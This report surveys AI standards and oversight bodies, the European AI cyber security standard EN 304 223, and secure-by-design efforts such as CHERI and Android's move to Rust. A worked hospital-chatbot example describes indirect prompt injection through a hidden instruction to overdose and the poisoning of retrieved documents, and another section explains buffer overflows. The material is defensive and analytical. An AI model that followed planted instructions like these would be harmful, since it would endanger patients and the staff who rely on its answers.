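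CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. In October, CAISSI issued guidance with the NSA and CISA on AI agents that take significant uninstructed actions during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, from technical controls to notifying the government. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

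The centre still tells companies how to test and what to do when something goes wrong. The pause affects its findings about particular models, and the July exception concerned a Chinese model. The last of the ten practices is to share information about incidents publicly, which is harder to ask of companies while the government withholds its own test results.

### Closeness to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. A month earlier, Reuters had relayed a report by The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Reuters said they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In the spring, Lutnick had already invited both men to help manage the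 centre. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI, but both describe a move towards having CAISSI staff report to the White House.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees a wider problem in the administration treating model safety as a national security issue. He thinks this favours secrecy and sidelines risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

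Others reply that a tiny office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

Neither side has much evidence yet. The Associated Press described no case in which an official had changed a finding, and in November the extra money was still only hoped for. The centre was not independent of politics before, either, since a cabinet secretary had reorganised it, renegotiated its agreements and brought in two White House officials to help run it. The critics' case is strongest on the combination of the new reporting line and the pause in publication, because outsiders cannot check unpublished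 model reviews for political influence and have to trust the people who receive them.

A third option is to build a larger institution outside the department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work. It proposes a research centre that the Commerce Department would sponsor, on a model the government already uses for other research. Scale would help with testing, but the laboratory would still need rules on publication because a sponsor can hold back results.

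### The ITU's database

The nearest international equivalent to the UK hub is the AI Standards Exchange Database. The ITU launched it on 11 July 2025, during a day of standards events it organised with ISO and IEC, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The database's partners include the UK hub, the engineers' association IEEE, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols.

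The database opened with more than 700 documents, and AI for Good, the ITU's AI programme, put the total at more than 870 in a 2026 briefing. The UK hub's database has over 500 standards. The two collections overlap, and the ITU's total includes technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements, so its higher total does not make it more complete.

Users can search by keyword or filter by industry and type of use, and see drafts as well as published standards. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) records a demonstration at the launch in which a search for health standards from IEEE returned three. The hospital's purchasing team could find those three in a minute, but would still have to work out whether any suits a triage tool.

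At the launch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that the number of standards often confuses governments and companies, and that some may overlap or be unfit for their purpose. A shared database makes overlaps easier to see, but removing them is harder because the steering committee consists of the bodies that publish the standards, and none has an obvious reason to tell users that its own standard is redundant. The UK hub has a milder form of this problem, since one of its partners, BSI, sells standards.

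The ITU has done less to bring newcomers into standards work. It promised training as the third part of the project, after the database and a section for news and networking, but the 2026 briefing still described it as forthcoming. No public study has examined who uses the database or what they do with the information.

### Canada and Germany

The main efforts in Canada and Germany have been narrower. Both countries gathered large groups of experts to work out which standards were missing.

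The Standards Council of Canada, a state-owned corporation, set up a collaborative on data governance in 2019 and later extended it to AI. Its 2021 roadmap made 35 recommendations, and that year's federal budget set aside C$8.6 million over five years for work on AI standards. The council also represents Canada at ISO and accredits certifiers. It therefore combines jobs that the UK divides between the hub, BSI and UKAS, and its experts can report gaps directly to the people who decide Canada's position. But the council is also less independent of the system that it asks newcomers to assess.

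In Germany, DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE, wrote a national roadmap for AI standards with support from the economics ministry. The second edition, published in December 2022 with contributions from more than 570 experts, identified 116 needs for new or better standards. Evaluators can count how many of these needs published standards have since met. That would measure output, though many of the standards might have appeared without the roadmap.

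Germany has kept practical testing separate from standards writing. Mission KI, a federally funded programme run by the national academy of engineering, opened centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern to help companies assess their AI systems against a voluntary quality standard. Companies can use these centres without taking part in writing standards.

### Convening, testing and advising in one body

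| Body | Main function | Funding | Powers | Independence | Published evaluation of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Standards Hub | Explains standards, trains and convenes | £1.3m for the pilot; current budget not public | None | Three partner institutes, with government backing | Yes, of the pilot (2023) |
| NIST's standards work | Coordinates, writes early drafts | Federal budget | Can propose texts, not impose them | Government agency | None known |
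| CAISSI | Tests models, writes guidance, advises | $10m a year | Voluntary agreements only | Part of the Commerce Department; reports of White House direction | None known |
| ITU database | Tracks standards | ITU and partners; cost not public | None | Steering committee of standards bodies | None known |
| Standards Council of Canada | Convenes, accredits | C$8.6m over five years for AI standards | Accredits certifiers | State-owned corporation | None known |
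| German roadmap and test centres | Identify gaps; help companies test | Federal support | None | DIN and DKE; academy of engineering | None known |

The comparison shows where the three jobs help each other and where they conflict. It cannot establish which arrangement leads to safer AI, because only one evaluation has been published and it could not measure any effect on standards.

Testers and standards committees have good reason to work closely together. Testers learn which properties of a model they can measure reliably, and a committee without this knowledge may write requirements that nobody can check. But testers handle confidential models and results that could help an attacker, while a standards convener needs open meetings and public drafts. NIST keeps the two jobs in separate units, which may have been useful in 2026. A month after officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public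 reports on its model reviews, the Information Technology Laboratory published its zero draft on documentation and invited public comment. If one office had done both jobs, a security order aimed at the tests could more easily have delayed the draft too.

Advising the government is harder to combine with testing. Ministers want advice early and in confidence, whereas buyers and researchers need test results they can read and challenge, including those that embarrass the government or a favoured company. One body can serve both groups if it publishes by default and someone other than the officials it advises decides on exceptions. CAISSI appears to lack that protection, since the administration it advises was able to pause its reports.

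## The European security standard for AI: how it was made and what it requires

EN 304 223, the standard the UK hub consulted on, began as advice from cyber security agencies and became a European standard just over two years later. The UK government had settled nearly all the requirements before the European vote began.

### From advice to a standard

On 27 November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with 21 other agencies and ministries. The guidelines are mainly for companies that build AI systems on a model that someone else hosts (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023). The agencies urged developers, managers and other decision-makers to read them, but set no requirements that a company could claim to meet.

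DSIT then rewrote the advice as a draft code with 12 principles and consulted the public on it between May and August 2024. It published the final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, adding a thirteenth principle. The Code is voluntary and supplements a separate government code for ordinary software. DSIT divided the Code into numbered provisions and used the "shall" and "should" wording of standards bodies.

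DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) explains that the department chose to take the Code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. ETSI's committee on securing AI published the text as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the Code came out.

ETSI's members now had a say, but the committee changed the provisions very little. It did connect the specification's roles to the EU's AI Act. ETSI (2025) notes that a developer can be a "provider" under the Act and a system operator can be a "deployer", or also a provider if it changes the system. The committee also listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the specification, including a superseded draft of NIST's risk framework, Cisco's framework for responsible AI and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.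 Taken literally, this list would have required a hospital following the specification to work through all 21.

ETSI needed the approval of national standards bodies such as BSI to turn the specification into a European Standard (EN). The approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard the day it closed. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard came out that December. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reported ETSI's announcement in January.

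The vote mainly changed the text's status. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia's version of ETSI's text took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published the text a week later. Following the standard is still voluntary, and Estonia's catalogue lists no EU law that the standard supports.

ETSI's most useful change to the wording was to turn the list of necessary documents into optional reading. The provisions are those of the UK Code with small edits, such as "can" in place of "may". The European vote therefore gave more authority to requirements that British officials had written.

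### What the hub's consultation could change

The AI Standards Hub held its online consultation on 6 November 2025, about a month before the vote closed. Issy Hall of DSIT, in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post on the hub's website, describes it as one of several listening and briefing activities that DSIT organised with BSI and the hub. She also explains the approval procedure and encourages organisations to read the specification and prepare for the standard. She reports that "a range of industry participants" attended, but not how many or what they said.

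The consultation did not change any duties, since those in the final standard match the ones DSIT had published in January. Participants may still have influenced how BSI voted, and Hall expected feedback from these events to shape later guidance. But the consultation is weak evidence that a hub improves standards by involving more people. To change the requirements, newcomers would have had to take part in the summer of 2024, when DSIT was still rewriting them.

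### What respondents objected to in 2024

DSIT received 123 responses to its draft, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Each of the 12 principles had the support of 83% to 90% of those who answered the question about it, and 80% of 116 respondents agreed with the plan to write a code and take it to ETSI. As with the hub's surveys, the respondents were probably keener on the subject than most people, so their objections are more informative than their support.

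Of 107 respondents, 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it did not, and the rest did not know. Even those who were satisfied asked for more detail more often than for anything else. DSIT called the 45% "a majority", which is true only among respondents who had an opinion, and gave this support as one reason for not adding more detailed provisions to the Code.

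DSIT instead commissioned a separate guide, John Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which gives examples for various types of AI system. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version. ETSI published its counterpart, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems*, in May 2025. Because the examples are in a separate guide, the standard is only 16 pages long, but an organisation can conform to it without following any of them.

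Other respondents thought the testing requirements were too prescriptive, especially as there was no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. DSIT cut four provisions to two. System operators must still test a system before deploying it, but using independent testers is only a recommendation.

The draft gave duties to "data controllers", a term that already has a meaning in data protection law, so DSIT replaced it with "data custodians". DSIT also added "affected entities" for people and technologies affected by AI they do not use, but the definition covers only those "not directly affected" by an AI system. Read literally, it leaves out a patient who receives the wrong dose because a nurse trusted a chatbot. The European standard uses the same wording, although only one recommendation, on support after a security incident, depends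 on it.

Of 65 organisations, 62% expected the requirements to cost them money or have other effects, but very few gave figures. DSIT replied that it believed good security cost less than a successful attack. This comparison leaves out how much the requirements reduce the chance of a successful attack, which DSIT did not estimate. If following them costs £100,000 a year and a breach would cost £2 million, they pay for themselves only if they lower the yearly chance of a breach by more than five percentage points.

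Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT pointed to the support for its voluntary approach and said it would focus on the global standard. Half of 100 respondents wanted further provisions, many of them on ethics, bias or safety. DSIT ruled those subjects out of scope but added the principle on retiring a system.

In at least one case, DSIT's response to feedback does not match the Code published with it. DSIT reported that it had made continuous monitoring of a system's infrastructure a requirement because of feedback, but the Code uses "should", which marks a recommendation. ETSI's specification and the European standard also use "should".

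### Requirements, recommendations and roles

The standard has 72 provisions, the same number that ETSI (2025) gave for the specification. Of these, 49 contain at least one requirement and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a requirement | Provisions with only recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Secure design; 3. Managing risks; 4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
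| Development | 5. Protecting assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

The recommendations are concentrated in the principles on human responsibility, testing and monitoring. Only four of the 15 provisions under those principles contain a requirement, compared with 45 of the other 57. This leniency matters because developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, so users of AI systems depend on people to test the systems, check their answers and notice when something goes wrong.

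A hospital might want a chatbot to answer staff questions from internal documents, such as drug protocols and rules on shift work. A software company could build it on a language model rented from a model provider. When a nurse types a question, the software searches the hospital's documents, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt and has the model write an answer based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The documents do not become part of the model's training data.

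The software company and the model provider are both developers, and the hospital is the system operator. The hospital's information governance team is the data custodian because it controls permissions for the data and its integrity. The nurse is an end-user. If the hospital built the chatbot itself, it would also be a developer.

Most requirements fall on developers, system operators or both. Data custodians share several of these, such as protecting sensitive data. The only requirement that applies to them alone is to make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data and the controls that protect that data.

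### Designing the chatbot

Before anyone builds the chatbot, the company or the hospital must document the security risks and the problem the chatbot is meant to solve. ETSI's guide suggests checking whether a simpler tool would work. An ordinary search page might meet the hospital's needs with much less risk.

Access rights are the most important design decision. Developers and system operators must give the chatbot only the permissions it needs on other systems and assess the risks. This chatbot needs to read certain folders, but not to send emails, change patient records or open personnel files. The guide recommends listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them.

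The search index also needs protection, because it holds the content of the documents in a numerical form that makes them easy to search. Restricting access to the original folder is therefore not enough. The guide recommends giving access to the index only to the people who need it.

*Injected instructions* are harder to deal with. Someone could upload a PDF with a hidden instruction to recommend ten times the usual dose. The company and the hospital must analyse threats like this and design the system to withstand attacks. ETSI mentions this attack, indirect prompt injection, in the standard's introduction but doesn't name it in any of the 72 provisions. Its examples for the threat analysis are data poisoning and two attacks that reveal information about training data. The guide, however, recommends that chatbot developers filter what users type and test for instructions hidden in PDFs.

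The standard does have a useful rule that developers must tell system operators about threats nobody can fully remove, and operators must tell end-users. The software company would have to warn the hospital that a document could manipulate the chatbot, and the hospital would have to warn its staff. That would give the nurse a reason to check a surprising dose, though a warning in a training session may not help much at the end of a night shift.

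The standard generally only recommends building in human oversight, but requires it if the company or hospital relies on it to control a risk. They must then also provide technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, if the hospital expects pharmacists to check the chatbot's answers about doses, each answer could include a link to the protocol it came from.

The hospital must also require all its staff to keep up with AI security threats. The provision makes no exception for staff who never use the chatbot, such as porters and cooks. An auditor could check who attended the training, but not how much of it they remember.

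### Building and testing it

*Poisoned documents* need not contain hidden instructions. Somebody could replace a drug protocol with a false one. In this chatbot, the danger is in documents that the model reads only when somebody asks a question, but ETSI's definition of data poisoning and the standard's detailed rules on recording where data came from cover only training data.

More general duties cover part of this risk. Developers, system operators and data custodians must keep an inventory of their assets, control versions and check data and inputs. However, the standard ties those checks to designing and revising the model, while hospital staff may upload new documents every day. ETSI's guide is more practical and recommends recording the source and time of all data such a chatbot retrieves, and backing up both the documents and the index.

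With those backups, the hospital could restore a clean collection after an attack. Being able to do so is only a recommendation, although DSIT originally made it a requirement before relaxing it after the consultation.

Among other duties at this stage, the software company must keep development separate from the live system, publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities, and prepare and test a plan for incidents. It must also evaluate the rented model itself rather than rely only on the provider's results. If the hospital chooses a poorly documented component, it must justify the choice in writing and share the explanation with its staff. The most useful effect of this requirement may be that it could embarrass the hospital.

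Some requirements do not apply to every system. For example, the guide marks the duty to release cryptographic hashes as not applicable to a chatbot like this one, because the company rents the model and does not pass it on. Two organisations can therefore conform to the standard while meeting different numbers of requirements, and an auditor would need to see their reasons for leaving any out.

Before launch, the hospital must test the chatbot with the company's support. It must also tell staff how the system uses and stores their data, what it is for, and how it can fail.

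### Running, updating and retiring it

The hospital must *log* what the system and its users do. ETSI's guide recommends recording details such as the time and session number, and advises against storing full questions and answers unless they are anonymous or needed to solve a problem. This protects a nurse who types in a patient's name, but it makes an attack harder to investigate, because the log would show that the nurse asked something at 2:14 a.m. but not what the chatbot replied. The guide also suggests recording which documents the chatbot retrieved, so an investigator could find a false protocol without reading private conversations.

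The standard recommends analysing the logs but does not require it. A hospital that collected logs but never analysed them could still meet every requirement on monitoring.

The software company must provide security *updates* where possible and notify the hospital, which must deliver them to its users. The hospital must also tell staff before it changes the model. This matters because a new model may follow a hidden instruction that the old one did not. But the standard only recommends new security tests after a major update. It separately requires developers and system operators to evaluate released models that they intend to use, so auditors might disagree about whether a new version counts as a released model and needs new tests.

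When the hospital retires the chatbot, the hospital and the company must involve the information governance team and securely delete the relevant data and settings, which under the guide include conversation logs. The hospital should decide beforehand how long to keep the logs, because an investigator may want them after the chatbot is retired.

The standard does not list records to keep for an audit. The last column of this table gives evidence that would fit the duties and the guide's examples.

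| Issue | Software company (developer) | Hospital (system operator) | Information governance team (data custodian) | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | Track versions; check data | Same, and plan for recovery; be able to restore a clean copy (recommended) | Keep an inventory; check data | History of changes to the documents; results of a trial restoration |
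| Injected instructions | Design against attacks; test; report threats it cannot resolve | Test before launch; warn staff | No separate duty | Threat analysis; tests with hidden instructions; dated warnings |
| Access rights | Grant only necessary permissions | Same | Match the system's use to the sensitivity of its data | A reason for each permission; the team's written approval |
| Logging | Keep an audit trail of models, data and prompts | Log system and user actions; analyse logs (recommended) | No separate duty | One answer traced back to its source document |
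| Updates | Supply updates; retest after major ones (recommended) | Deliver updates; announce model changes | No separate duty | Update notices; test results for the current version |
| Retirement | Delete data and settings | Same | Take part in the process | Deletion records, including for the supplier's copies |

### Which provisions an auditor can check

Hall describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", and some of them are. Anyone can check the software company's website for a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. An auditor can compare the chatbot's permissions with its functions, try to open a restricted folder, or look for a given day's log entries.

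Many other provisions require a process, such as a threat analysis, a risk assessment or a recovery plan. An auditor can confirm that the document exists and is up to date, but those checks don't show whether the analysis is good. The standard also lets system operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. Two hospitals could therefore find the same weakness in the same chatbot and both conform, even if only one fixed it.

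The guide does little to narrow this range. According to ETSI, it does not cover how to verify conformity, and it defines "regularly" as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

The duty to withstand adversarial attacks matters most for security and is the hardest to check, because ETSI does not specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. Even a perfect score cannot rule out a serious weakness. Suppose a tester hides instructions in 100 documents and the chatbot ignores them all. The highest success rate *p* compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so *p* is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who planted 50 such documents would have a roughly 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, whereas real attackers learn from their failures.

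ETSI has dealt with a similar problem before, for internet-connected consumer devices. Its security standard for them has a companion document with a method for assessing products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. Germany's federal cyber security office said that the method makes test results comparable. TS 104 216 has the same purpose for AI, which is harder to test. A tester can establish whether a camera comes with an easily guessed password, but can't try every malicious instruction on an AI system, because there are practically unlimited ways to word one.

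### Who uses the standard

Ireland provides an early example of a government building on the standard. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), draws mainly on EN 304 223. The guidelines condense the standard's 13 principles to seven and turn its provisions into questions, such as whether a public body has completed its threat analysis. They are more specific than the standard in naming prompt injection among the attacks to test for.

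The Irish guidelines are only advisory, and NCSC-IE refers organisations that want formal conformance to ETSI's own documents. They show that a national agency found the standard useful as a source, but not that hospitals or government departments follow it. ETSI published no adoption figures with the standard.

The evidence on results has a similar gap. DSIT told respondents that the requirements would reduce the likelihood of cyber attacks, but supported this with reasoning rather than measurements. By December 2026, the standard was a year old, and the deadline for national bodies to adopt it had passed two months earlier. A later comparison between organisations that follow the standard and those that do not would still need care because, as with counts of vulnerabilities, organisations that look harder for problems also report more of them.

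## Secure-by-design programmes for software and chips

EN 304 223 is too new to show whether security by design works. But AI systems run on ordinary operating systems, databases and processors, which governments and companies have spent longer trying to make secure from the start. Three efforts offer some evidence: a pledge that the US agency CISA asks software companies to sign, a British programme to redesign the processor, and Google's switch to safer programming languages for Android, which has produced by far the most convincing results.

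### What companies promise in the CISA pledge

CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 companies, a year after it began the wider campaign. According to MeriTalk, the first signatories included Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is open to makers of business software, whether customers run it on their own machines or use it online. Each company promises a good-faith effort to show measurable progress towards seven goals within a year of signing.

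Two of the goals are for companies to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and to ship fewer products with default passwords that attackers can look up. Two others are to eliminate whole classes of flaws and to get more customers to install patches. The remaining goals are to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, publish detailed records of the vulnerabilities found, and give customers the data they need to investigate a break-in.

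A pledge of "measurable progress" sets no minimum, so a company that raises the use of multi-factor authentication from 10% to 12% of its customers has kept its promise, even though most are still exposed. CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives objected, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What the signatories have shown

Six months into the pledge, 248 companies had signed. Jack Cable, who helped lead the campaign, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 15 reports so far showed measurable progress. The other companies still had time, since each had a year from the date it signed. Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. Microsoft went beyond the pledge and committed to publishing a record of every vulnerability in its cloud products, including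 those that customers do not have to fix themselves.

Cable said that CISA would not remove companies that failed to make progress, but would link to signatories' reports on a web page, where anyone could see who had published nothing. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies, about 4% of the more than 250 that had signed. The list probably understates how many had reported, because it omitted Okta and Sophos, which had described their progress months earlier. Being listed is also weak evidence of security, since CISA states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge".

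Even a real improvement may have had another cause. For example, the list includes an announcement by Snowflake, a cloud data company, that it would block password-only logins. In 2024, attackers had used stolen passwords to take data from the accounts of Snowflake customers who lacked multi-factor authentication, so the company had good reason to make this change anyway.

Cable wanted a civil society group to judge the signatories' progress, so that CISA would not be judging an effort it had organised. As of early December 2026, no such review appears to be public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows that outsiders can do this kind of work. It scored 16 companies on the AI commitments they had made to the US government. The average was about 53%, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. Companies did particularly badly on protecting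 model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The scores let a buyer compare what each company has done about the same promise, but they do not measure how secure the companies are.

### The pledge in 2026

The three senior advisers who built the campaign have left. Cable departed at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek took the Trump administration's resignation offer in April 2025. CISA's acting director said at the time that the agency remained committed to the principles but that its approach would "evolve".

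Companies have kept signing CISA's pledge, and the agency's list had 367 names in July, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Jamison's *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) reported that a CISA official presented new guidance on vulnerability reporting that month as support for the campaign. In October, CISA released a strategy in which it promised data-driven guidance on software security. The agency has to submit a plan with measures of success within 180 days, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). It will have to do so while still recovering from major staff cuts, which Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) described.

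Some of the measuring may move outside government. In November 2026, Zabierek and Lord announced a nonprofit that aims to measure the state of software security (*Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, 2026). They know the subject well but would not be neutral judges of a pledge they used to run.

CISA has published better evidence for the pledge's aims than for its results. In August 2026, it reviewed its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used and found that 41.5% of the entries belong to types of flaw that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. This shows how much companies could gain by eliminating a few classes of flaw. But the catalogue also covers companies that never signed the pledge and flaws from before it existed, so the figure can't establish that voluntary pledges have underdelivered, as Help Net Security's *CISA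 review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) suggests.

### How a memory error lets an attacker in

Memory errors are one of these classes. Suppose a hospital program asks for the name of a ward and reserves 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the answer. This is enough for 16 plain letters. The next byte in memory records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 for no and 1 for yes.

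Much of the world's system software is written in C and C++, which let a program copy a user's answer into a 16-byte buffer without checking that it fits. If the next byte in memory records whether the user is an administrator, an attacker can send 17 bytes, the last of them a 1, and the program will treat the attacker as an administrator.

Reading too far is also dangerous. If an attacker can get the program to return 500 bytes from the 16-byte buffer, the other 484 may contain passwords or parts of a patient's record. Another common mistake is to keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, when another part of the program may have stored something else there.

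### How CHERI refuses the access

Programs find things in memory with pointers. An ordinary pointer contains only the number of a location, with no record of where a buffer ends, so the processor carries out a write past the end like any other. CHERI, a processor design that came out of about ten years of research led by the University of Cambridge, replaces the pointer with a "capability". This contains the location, the limits of the memory that the program may reach through it, and permissions such as reading, writing or running the contents as code.

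Suppose the buffer occupies locations 1000 to 1015. When the program reserves the buffer, the capability receives those limits. The processor then checks every use of the capability against its limits and permissions. It allows a write to location 1015 but refuses one to 1016, which holds the administrator setting, and the program normally stops.

An attacker who could rewrite the limits could bypass the check, so the processor keeps a hidden tag for each capability. If anything overwrites a capability as ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and no longer accepts the capability. Software can use an existing capability to make a new one with narrower limits or fewer permissions, but it cannot widen the limits or add permissions.

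Developers can use the same mechanism to split a program into compartments. Goodacre (2024), who directed the British programme, presented this as a way to limit the damage from remaining flaws. In the hospital's chatbot, for example, the part that opens uploaded PDFs could run without any capability for the memory that holds the login keys.

CHERI does not catch every memory error. If one capability covers a whole record containing both the ward name and the administrator setting, the 17th write is within its limits and goes through. CHERI also needs additional software to catch a program using memory it has already given up. A refused access usually stops the program, so an attacker may still be able to knock the chatbot offline, though that is much better than a leak of patient records.

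### What Digital Security by Design built

Chip makers had little reason to adopt CHERI on their own. They did not want to build processors that had no software, software companies did not write for processors that did not exist, and most customers did not know enough about the risk to ask for either. UKRI, the public research funder, set up the Digital Security by Design programme in 2019 to break this deadlock. The government put in £70 million and expected at least £117 million from industry.

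The main product was the Morello board, a test computer with a prototype processor from the chip designer Arm. Arm based the processor on the Neoverse N1, a design that major cloud providers use in servers, according to *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Dozens of British companies and universities received boards to test their own software. The programme later paid for two simpler boards, Sonata and Symphony, with the kind of small processor found in connected devices.

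UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), by the consultancy RSM, judges the programme a success against its original objectives for activities and outputs. It reports more than £238 million of private co-investment, twice the target. However, nearly £132 million of this was companies' own related research, beyond the activities the programme funded. Without it, the total is about £106 million, below the target, though the target may have been meant to include such spending. The evaluation does not establish how much of this research Google, Microsoft and others would have done anyway.

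RSM and UKRI decided at the start that a comparison group was not feasible, because there were few projects and rejected applicants were unlikely to find other ways to develop new hardware. RSM instead relied mainly on programme documents and on interviews with experts and the people who ran or led the funded work. This is a reasonable way to find out what the programme built, but most interviewees had a stake in its success.

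The evaluation found that the programme had not yet reduced cyber attacks, because no live products used the technology. The original plan was for Arm to include CHERI in a standard design, from which it would spread to mobile phones. The evaluators now think this unlikely in the medium term, because nobody will pay to adapt so much existing software unless a major phone or software company demands it. The programme proved that the chip could be built, but much of the original deadlock remains.

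CHERI will probably reach the market sooner in small processors for connected devices. Three companies had announced plans to sell CHERI processors in 2025, although another part of the evaluation allowed for a delay until early 2026. The evaluators suggest that the government could create demand by setting standards for memory safety and favouring CHERI when it buys equipment for critical uses.

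### How many flaws CHERI would stop, and at what cost

Official figures for CHERI's benefits differ slightly. In its mid-term report, UKRI (2025) cites theoretical studies suggesting that CHERI could have prevented about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that led to past security patches. The final evaluation says that funded projects showed CHERI could mitigate 70% of known memory-safety vulnerabilities. It also says that memory-safety problems make up about 70% of all reported vulnerabilities.

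If 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors and CHERI stops 70% of those, it would stop about 49% of all vulnerabilities (0.7 × 0.7). To stop two-thirds, it would have to catch 95% of memory errors (0.667 ÷ 0.7). The studies may have used different sets of flaws, or one report may have misstated what its percentage refers to. Even 49% would be a large gain from one change, but the University of Oxford overstates the case when it says CHERI ensures that attackers cannot exploit any memory access bugs.

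Studies of past flaws are a fair test of whether CHERI would have blocked a particular mistake, but they cannot show how attackers would respond. If half of the vulnerabilities in a hospital's systems disappeared, criminals might give up or exploit those that remained.

The evaluation also expects less downtime. It mentions the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which reportedly cost $5.4 billion, and attributes it to memory-unsafe programming. The outage is a poor example because it was a mass crash, and a processor that blocks a memory access can also crash the program that attempted it.

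It is still uncertain how much CHERI slows programs down. Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers, so programs with many pointers need more memory and move more data. CTSRD-CHERI's *Dynamic performance*, written by the design's developers, explains that the programme allowed only one year to develop Morello, and that the chip's speed is not a guide to how fast a commercial one would be. Until somebody sells a server processor with CHERI, the slowdown in a data centre can only be estimated.

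The programming time required is clearer. The evaluation reports that CHERI requires minimal changes to code, but also calls the work of updating phone software prohibitive. Both can be true, because small changes to each program add up across a whole operating system and the thousands of programs that depend on it.

### What happened when Android changed languages

Developers can also prevent memory errors without a new chip. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the program checks the length of the ward name and stops before it writes a 17th byte. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, also rejects code that would use memory after releasing it.

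Rewriting old C and C++ programs in such a language can take years. Google instead concentrated on new code for Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. The approach relies on the fact that flaws in old code become rarer as people find and fix them, while most new flaws come with new code.

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and from 76% to 24% of all its vulnerabilities, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. The 68% in the title is the fall in the share. The number fell by more than 77%, which is the more important result because a share can also shrink when other kinds of flaw become more common. Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025. He published this about two months before the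 year ended but expected the figure to change very little.

Vander Stoep also compared the vulnerability rate of Rust code with that of C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million.

A rate calculated from a single flaw is very uncertain. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, so chance cannot explain the difference.

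The age of the code is a more serious problem, because researchers and attackers have had much longer to find flaws in Android's C and C++ than in its Rust. But even if they had so far found only one in ten of the memory flaws in the Rust code, its true rate would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Google also did not assign projects to languages at random, so the C and C++ code may have included more difficult work. This could explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of several hundred.

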